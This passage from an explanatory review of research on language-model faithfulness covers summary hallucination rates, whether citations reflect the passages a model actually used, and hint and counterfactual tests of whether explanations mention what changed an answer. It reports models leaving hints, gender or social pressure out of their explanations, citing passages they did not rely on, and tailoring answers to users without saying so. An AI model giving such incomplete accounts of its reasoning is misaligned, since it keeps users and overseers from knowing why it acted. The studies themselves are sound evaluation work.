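Several of the models with high rates on Vectara's new test are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. This seems odd, since summarizing is a simple task. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* used the original articles to compare four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly.

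| Answers directly | Hallucination rate | Reasons first | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but the difference was large in only two. Other results are mixed. A 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists o3-mini, a reasoning model, at 0.8 percent on the original articles, lower than any model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, had the highest score in Cheng and colleagues' FACTS Grounding results and the lowest hallucination rate of the twelve models that Tamber and colleagues list. But o3 scored below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first.

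The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More* cites OpenAI's finding that o3 and o4-mini hallucinate more often than o1 and o3-mini. But all four are reasoning models, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the difference.

After an experiment that reused DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text, Xu and Mendelevitch concluded in Vectara's post on the model that reasoning was not the main cause of its high hallucination rate. R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding true facts that were not in the article. FaithBench's annotators would call these additions benign, but they count against the model because Vectara's prompt forbids them.

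Counting such additions can change how models rank. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, and seventh when they also counted benign and questionable ones.

The measured failure rate also depends on the checker. Tamber and colleagues had three judge models assess the same 511 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges found hallucinations in 31, 52 and 71 of the answers, or 6, 10 and 14 percent. A difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the checker.

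Longer answers could also explain part of the gap. Suppose each claim has a 2 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being unsupported, the chance that an answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 18 percent for 10 claims and 55 percent for 40. Both answers would have an expected FActScore of 0.98, but a test that fails an answer for one bad claim would fail the longer answer about three times as often. FACTS Grounding uses such a rule and sets no general limit on length. Vectara's limit grows with the article, so a summary of a 10,000-word article can run to 2,000 words. The higher failure rates for long articles may therefore come from longer summaries, harder reading, or both.

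Reasoning may still make some models' summaries less faithful, and the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is too large to dismiss. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule. The differences among reasoning models are larger than most of the differences between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, so a teacher would learn more from testing a particular model than from knowing that it reasons.

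### What a perfect claim score can miss

The FActScore formula has no term for omissions, so a summary of the cress report that said only "The student grew cress in two trays" would score 1, as would a word-for-word copy of the report. FACTS Grounding's rule against evasive answers excludes the emptiest ones, but a detailed summary that omits the control tray could still pass.

Another test in Cheng and colleagues' set, which asks questions about images, does check for omissions. People listed the facts that a good answer to each question must include, and a judge model scores answers separately for including those facts and for avoiding contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (in 64.7 percent of answers, compared with 58.8 percent), but Gemini more often included enough of the essential facts (67.7 percent, compared with 59.9 percent). The judge's ratings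 matched people's less closely on missing facts (macro-F1 of 72.3) than on contradictions (78.2). A teacher could write a list of essential facts for a textbook chapter and reuse it every year.

A change of emphasis is harder to catch, because the summary may not leave anything out. Suppose the student spends two pages on the results and one sentence on some spilled water. A summary that opens with the spill and leaves the results until the end could include every important fact and still make the experiment sound botched. Claim scores don't measure the order of the claims or the space each one gets.

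*Overgeneralization* turns a limited finding into a broad one. If the student wrote, "In my two trays, the fertilized cress was taller after ten days," a model might summarize this as "Fertilizer makes cress grow taller." The summary would fail a strict entailment check, because two trays can't establish a general fact about cress. It may still pass in practice, because Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document, and many readers would agree here.

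Splitting a summary into claims can also hide this error. Suppose the summary correctly limits the result to "this trial", but the program shortens the claim to "fertilized cress grew taller". The checker then approves a broader claim than the summary made, and it would also approve a summary that left out the limit. Anyone checking a summary by hand can look for words such as "some", "may" and "in this trial" in the source and see whether the summary kept them.

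## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

Many study tools use a textbook to answer questions and put a number after each sentence to show which passage it came from. Suppose the student with the cress report asks such a tool what a control group is for. It answers, "A control group shows what happens without the treatment [2]." The student opens passage 2 and finds the same statement, so the passage supports the sentence. But the model may not have used the passage, since it could have written such a common definition from memory.

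A student who only wants to know whether a definition is right just needs the cited passage to support it. Whether the model used the passage matters to a school that treats good citations as a sign that the tool will follow the textbook, even where the textbook's definitions are unusual. It also matters in grading, where a model may cite a line of the rubric as the reason for a mark.

### Measuring support

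*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used standard. A sentence *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passage. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". An annotator first uses the conversation to work out who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to. The passage doesn't state Harrison's age, but a reader can calculate it from his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, so the reply passes.

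An experiment by Rashkin and colleagues shows that a document can support an answer the model produced without using it. They trained small models to answer questions, giving some of them the document that contained the answer and withholding it from others. Among answers that annotators could understand, the document supported 87 to 88 percent of those from models that had it and 22 to 25 percent of those from models that had never seen it.

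Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the measurement with an entailment model. Their test, ALCE, gives two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to that support. If φ is 1 when a text entails a sentence and 0 when it doesn't, a citation *c* from the set *C* attached to sentence *s* is irrelevant when

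$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A cited passage is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support the sentence without it. An example is the sentence "The experiment used cress and ran for ten days [2][4][5]." Passage 4 names the plant, passage 5 gives the length, and passage 2 is about watering. The sentence has a recall of 1, but its precision is 2/3 because passage 2 is irrelevant.

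Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages. A separate program then gave each sentence a citation to the best match among 100 retrieved passages. The answers contained 38.3 percent of the expected facts, compared with 40.4 percent when ChatGPT had passages to read. Citation recall was much lower, at 26.7 percent compared with 73.6 percent. Even so, roughly a quarter of the sentences had a fully supporting citation to a passage that ChatGPT had never received. A better matching program would raise that figure without changing how ChatGPT produced its answers.

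Recent systems still often fail even to cite pages that support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the strongest models, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but factual accuracy against those pages was only 39 to 77 percent. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which the linked page supported the claim for 78 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94 percent of those from Claude with search.

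### Answering first and citing afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. The paper uses the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. For example, a model might produce "The capital of Germany is Berlin" this way. Its citation would be correct but unfaithful if the passage names the capital, and also incorrect if the passage is only about Berlin's nightlife.

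To test for it, they used Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, and gave it questions from real users with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

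| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase. Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when they summarize it as up to 57 percent of citations being unfaithful, because the 57 percent is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and ordinary passages contain no planted phrases.

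The experiment also lacked a control group. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with one, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared how often the model cited a passage with and without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still among the passages it was given.

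Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation in 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 2.9 percent on a set about other web pages. When the model had already cited the passage for another sentence, planting the words raised the rate at which it cited the passage for the sentence in question by 11 to 20 percentage points. The control without planted words mattered most for these passages. The model cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time with the planted words, but 100 percent of the time without them, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited.

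They acknowledge that the model could have been following instructions when it cited the cartoon passage, since it was told to answer only from the passages and the planted words are in that one. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read it in the Ledger article and then attached the wrong number. In both cases, though, the citation followed matching words rather than the passage with the evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining the internal activity of another small model.

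Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers to search questions. None had more faithful citations than the original, and one had slightly less faithful citations. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but not one of two or three.

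### Changing a fact in the passages

If a model copies a fact from a passage, changing the fact there should change the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the supplied passages. When they changed the start date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the true date, 1037, from memory, but cited two of the altered passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model took its answer, 1967, from the passages.

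Across six small models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Larger Qwen models generally had higher rates than smaller ones. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for other answers. An early version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates of answers from memory because it changed dates in the passages but left the original dates in the titles, where the models could still read them.

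The rate also depends on how much the date changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 percent when the new date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an implausible date may still have processed the passage correctly. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date and added that the source seemed to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, which is close to reliance on memory only when the false date is believable.

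A model may follow a passage even when it already knows the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested facts without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them, or 87 percent. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure from a different method. When memory and the supplied text were each enough to answer a question, a probe (a simple predictor trained on a model's activations) attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the text. Unused citations therefore seem to be a minority in these tests, but readers can't tell from the page which ones they are.

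Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checkers didn't identify answers from memory either. The four they tested did about as well as chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't fully explain the result, because they had edited the passages to disagree with such answers. A good checker should have detected that 1037 and 1866 are different dates. Their explanation applies better to ordinary use, where the passage agrees with the answer and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

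### Removing passages

Another way to test whether the model used a passage is to remove it and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If removing a passage lowers the sentence's probability from 90 to 10 percent, the log-probability drops by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. If removing the passage makes no difference, the drop is zero.

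Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed this into a scoring method. ContextCite removes a random selection of passages or sentences, records the probability *p* that the model would still write the original sentence, and repeats this for other random selections. It then fits the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if passage *j* was present and 0 if it was removed. The left side, called the log-odds, can take any value, which suits an equation of this kind better than a probability limited to between 0 and 1. Each weight *w<sub>j</sub>* becomes that passage's score.

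The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of the small ones to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a generated sentence usually depends on only a few parts of a document. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 random removals were enough to find the two sentences that mattered most. In tests on question answering and summarization, ContextCite predicted the effects of removals as well as or better than the alternatives, including one based on the model's attention to each sentence.

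Removing sentences from the input can also reveal text that a model misread. No sentence in the cress report supports the comment "Your report has no control group", so a search for support finds nothing. But if removing the sentence "Both trays got the same light" makes the comment much less likely, the teacher has a clue to where the model went wrong.

The effect of removing a passage is harder to interpret when another passage repeats the same fact. Suppose a model is given three textbook passages and writes, "The experiment runs for ten days." The chapter text gives the length, the chapter summary repeats it, and the third passage is about light. The model has a 90 percent chance of writing the sentence if it has the chapter text, the summary or both, and a 10 percent chance if it has neither. Removing any one passage leaves the chance at 90 percent, so a test that removes one at a time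 gives all three a score of zero. Those scores would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the book.

Random removals sometimes take out both copies, which lowers the probability from 90 percent to 10 percent and the log-odds from 2.2 to −2.2. Whenever the chapter text is present, the log-odds are 2.2. When it is absent, the summary is present half the time, so the log-odds average zero. The chapter text therefore gets a weight of 2.2, before LASSO's penalty shrinks it slightly. The summary gets the same weight, and the passage about light gets zero. Each copy gets half the 4.4 that the chapter text would have received if it alone had given the length.

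The equation adds weights together, so it can't represent "either one is enough" exactly.

| Copies of the fact present | Actual probability | Probability from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 96% |
| One | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about one in five questions in a test on long documents relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. They gave four models pages with repeated facts and covered either the marked location or every copy they had found. The models still gave 76 to 94 percent of their correct answers when only the marked location was covered, but 20 to 53 percent when every copy was covered. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four, still gave 94 and 53 percent. These percentages are rough because each model had only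 25 to 32 correct answers before anything was covered. Textbooks probably have the same problem, since their summaries and glossaries repeat facts.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on documents with repeated facts. The marked location got about a third of the score it would have received without copies. Covering every copy can show that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model read.

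Memory can hide a passage's influence in the same way. If the model would write "A control group shows what happens without the treatment" with a probability of 90 percent even without the textbook, removing the definition changes nothing, and the definition gets the same score as a passage about light. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite and three similar methods and found that their scores couldn't reliably separate facts a model had learned in training from facts it had only in the prompt. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. A high score is good evidence that a passage influenced the sentence, but a low score could mean that the passage was irrelevant, that another passage repeated it, or that the model already knew the fact.

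According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a particular sentence, which companies that offer models only through an online service typically don't provide. A teacher can still delete a passage, ask again several times and compare the answers, but this will miss changes in probability too small to alter the wording.

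### Why quotations are easier to check

A tool can also quote the source word for word. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives the example of a moderation system that removes a comment for containing a personal attack. Its explanation says that the comment includes a certain swear word, which is true and sounds convincing. But quoting the whole sentence shows that the writer was praising a restaurant's barbecue. The explanation leaves out the context the reader needs to reject the decision.

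A program can confirm a quotation by searching the source for its exact text, without judging whether two wordings mean the same thing. A person still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. In Elbakian and Carton's tests, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 returned at least one valid quotation in more than 95 percent of cases on three of five sets of documents. On a set of long scientific articles, a GPT-4 variant returned none in 40 percent of cases, and Gemini returned none in 25 percent. Both models are now old, but the search works equally well on quotations from any model.

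But readers often prefer paraphrases. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared answers ranging from lists of quotations to free rewriting. Between the quotations and the freest rewriting, people's ratings of usefulness more than tripled, while the share of text with supporting citations fell by more than half. The freer answers also took longer to check. A study tool could show a paraphrase for learning and the quoted passage beneath it for checking.

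Quotations work less well for claims that something is missing, because no sentence in a report can prove that the report has no control group. A teacher can require the model to quote how the student treated each tray before it comments on the method. For the cress report, the quotation would be "Tray B, the control tray, had only water", which contradicts the comment. Even an exact quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on it, because a model can choose a mark for one reason and then find a suitable sentence to quote.

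## Do models mention what changed their answers?

A teacher who suspects that the cress report lost marks for being short can have the model grade a longer version describing the same experiment. If the mark rises from 6 to 7, length probably influenced the original mark. In that case, if the model's comment on the original report mentioned only the number of measurements, the comment left out a real cause.

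In most tests of this kind, the tester adds or alters one detail in the input, sees whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions that detail. Researchers call the altered input a *counterfactual*. The method needs no access to the model's activations, so a teacher can use it on a commercial model. But it can only find influences that the tester thinks to test. A model that grades essays and openly mentions length could still favor certain students' names without mentioning them.

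### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test for chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features affected the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the design roughly holds the reasoning constant while the answer varies. If a model gives the same kind of reasons in both cases, those reasons can't explain why its answers differ.

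In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C or grading code that accepts only C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

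Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the formula, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m}{n},\ 1\right\}$$

where *n* is the number of answers that switched to the hint and *m* is how many of their explanations mention it. The factor α is at most 1, and it is lower when more of the switches would have happened anyway. If 100 answers switch, 36 explanations mention the hint and α is 0.9, the score is 0.40.

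Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He paired 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the answer to the hinted one. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. The rate of open reliance ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

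| Content of the hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Of the influences that changed their answers, models mentioned social pressure least often. It is also the one a teacher is most likely to introduce by accident. An instruction such as "I'd expect this one to get about a 6" is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

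In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 percent of the answers that the hint had changed, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently.

### What the user gets to read

These rates are for the chain of thought, which a student may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, 32.4 percent had such words in both places, 55.4 percent had them only in the reasoning, and 11.8 percent had them in neither. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained them 93 percent of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did.

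The word search was crude because, for the hint about the grading system, it looked for words such as "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a long chain of thought for other reasons. This could make the gap look larger than it is, but such matches probably don't explain all of a gap this large. A grading tool that shows only the final comment may therefore hide an acknowledgment the model wrote in its chain of thought.

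Anthropic's reports on some recent Claude models said that hint tests had become uninformative because the models seldom used the hints. The post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, based on research by an automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this. All thirty models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. However, the testers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

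A model can also pick up a cue from a file it looks up while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a search of emails or notes. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

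All fifteen models were less likely to mention tailoring their answer to a cue when the cue came from a search, and also when they had to infer it. The gap for searched cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This suggests that a school grading tool with access to a student's past marks needs its own test, because a model that mentions following a teacher's remark may not mention using a record it looked up.

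### Changing a whole concept

In ordinary use, the possible influences on an answer are already in the input, and nobody plants a hint. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore vary the concepts in a question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A, now a woman, 70 percent of the time.

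The explanations mentioned the candidates' traits and skills in more than 80 percent of trials and age in more than 60 percent, but never gender. Each explanation would have looked reasonable on its own, since problem-solving and a 54-year-old's experience both matter in nursing. A reader could notice the omission only by comparing the two sets of trials.

To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues have a second model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They measure the effect of concept *C* on the answers to question *x* as

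$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where *V* is the set of alternative values for the concept and *P* gives the probability of each answer *Y*. *D<sub>KL</sub>*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. For the gender swap, it is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

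They then measure how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. The explanations never cite gender. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept affects the answer and how often the explanations cite it.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the order may not mean much, and newer models have replaced all three. One of the questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The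 mention of wealth had made them decline more often, and their explanations left that out.

The test also detects explanations that cite things with little influence. In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Luo and colleagues call omitting an influential factor *incompleteness* and citing one with little influence *unsoundness*. A comment on the cress report has both faults if it attributes the mark to the single round of measurements when length decided it.

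Changing one concept at a time is harder with student work. A model can swap two candidates' genders without changing anything else, but a longer lab report usually contains more detail, which may deserve marks. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated like this. A teacher could lengthen the report by repeating points, but the model grading it might then lower the mark because of the repetition.

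Luo and colleagues use the same idea to repair an answer. Their program finds the concepts that an explanation doesn't credit, removes them from the input, and asks the model again in a new conversation. For example, if the explanation for choosing a nurse doesn't mention gender, the model has to choose again with gender removed from the input. On questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between a concept's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. A school could similarly remove names or correct spelling before reports are graded, but it couldn't remove a report's length.

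### A score that counts unnecessary mentions

A model could pass a hint test by listing everything in the prompt as a reason. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, then record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word.

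In one case, the text described a teacher warning students to behave in a museum. A model answered that the text neither supported nor contradicted the statement that she was trying to have her class enjoy the trip. When "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction" and mentioned the word in its explanation. In another case, the text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. When "greyish" was added before "building", the model's answer changed from undecided to confident that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish".

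The *Phi-CCT* score is the correlation between influence and mention over many insertions. (CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test, and phi is the usual name for a correlation between two yes-or-no measurements.) Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 20 | 10 |
| Did not change the answer | 10 | 60 |

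The score multiplies the two counts in which influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 60 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{30 \times 70 \times 30 \times 70}} = \frac{1100}{2100} \approx 0.52$$

A score of 1 would mean that the model mentions exactly the insertions that matter, and a score of 0 would mean that we can't learn anything from its mentions about which insertions matter. An older test uses only the top row and would give this model 20 out of 30, or 67 percent.

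A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation would get 100 percent on the older test. It gets no credit on Phi-CCT, because it mentions every inserted word whether or not that word influenced the answer. The top of the fraction is 30 × 0 − 0 × 70, which is zero. (The bottom is also zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined, and testers count it as no correlation.) A model that mentions 90 percent of insertions at random gets no credit either. It would mention 27 of the 30 influential words and 63 of the other 70, and 27 × 7 − 3 × 63 is also zero.

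Phi-CCT depends on how often insertions change the model's answer. On one of Siegel and colleagues' question sets, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. If the model in the table still mentioned two-thirds of influential words and one-seventh of the others, but only 1.4 percent of words were influential, its Phi-CCT would fall from 0.52 to 0.17. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose a score based on those two rates, which don't depend on how rare influential words are.

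### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones scored better on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend. Models rewrote inputs to try to change their own answers, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Young found almost no relationship between model size and how often models acknowledged hints, and in Matton and colleagues' tests the oldest and weakest model had the highest score.

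The difference may come from the kind of influence being tested. Siegel and colleagues used everyday common-sense questions, where the real reason for an answer is usually respectable. They warn that their results may not carry over to cases where a person would disapprove of the real reason. Both kinds of reason can affect a grade. A larger model may be better at reporting that a missing control group lowered the mark, but no better at reporting that a student's name did.

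### Training models to mention influences

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a training signal based on whether added text changes a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions that text. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan did so to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might change its answer to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

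The researchers worked with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They used two kinds of insertion, a random word and a biased hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They first tried *supervised training*, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers. Each example asked whether a given insertion had changed the model's own answer, and the correct reply was yes or no.

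The models learned to do this fairly well. For random words, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the same models to explain an answer, they still failed to mention the influences they could now detect. A model can apparently have the information needed for a faithful explanation and leave it out.

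Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the explanations. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had influenced the answer or left out one that hadn't. Half of the insertions in the training data were influential, so a model that always mentioned insertions, or never did, would earn only half the possible reward.

On random words, Phi-CCT scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. On biased hints, they rose to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The paper gives the same two figures for biased hints in the supervised experiment, which measured something else, so one pair may be a copying error. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence.

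The trained models' ability to disclose what changed their answers carried over to new sets of questions, but barely to the other kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on biased hints after training on random words, but training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A grading model trained to disclose a teacher's hints might therefore still not disclose that a report's length affected the grade.

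Before reinforcement learning began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions influenced the model's answers, but they did not update these records as the model changed. Part of the improvement could come from the model's answers drifting to fit the old records, and the researchers did not measure how much.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid one word of a text at a time to find the one that most affected a model's answer, then trained the model to name it. For "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". After training, removing the word the model named changed its answer more often. For the smaller of two models, the rate on one task rose from 12 to 30 percent. Training in one style of explanation also helped with others, such as rewriting the sentence to reverse the answer.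 These were older models giving one-word explanations, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a paragraph of feedback.

### Odd edits and chance

Inserting random words often produces strange sentences, such as one in which a man is "transparently walking". If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to the oddness. Siegel and colleagues had a model rate the sentences for naturalness and kept only the top 5 percent, because many in the top 20 percent were still highly unnatural. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise the related problem that language models are so sensitive to wording that removing a comma can change an answer. It isn't clear what a faithful explanation should include then, and a student would learn nothing from being told they got a 6 because of a comma.

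Random variation in a model's answers can also be mistaken for the effect of an edit. If a model gives the cress report a 6 with a probability of 73 percent and a 7 otherwise, two marks for the same text will differ 39 percent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Matton and colleagues therefore collect 50 answers to each version of a question. Other researchers use a temperature of zero, which can't show whether an edit made a 7 slightly more likely.

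Hint tests have a less obvious version of this problem when the hint is correct. To test a correct hint, researchers need questions that the model gets wrong without it. In the Redwood Research project, models answered about 41 percent of these questions correctly at least once when asked again without the hint. A model that solved such a question by itself on the second try would seem to have used the hint without saying so. Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't fix this because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options. With all the questions included, models typically acknowledged wrong hints 34 percentage points more often than correct ones. Excluding the questions they could sometimes solve by themselves reduced the gap to 19 points.

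### Who decides what counts as a mention?

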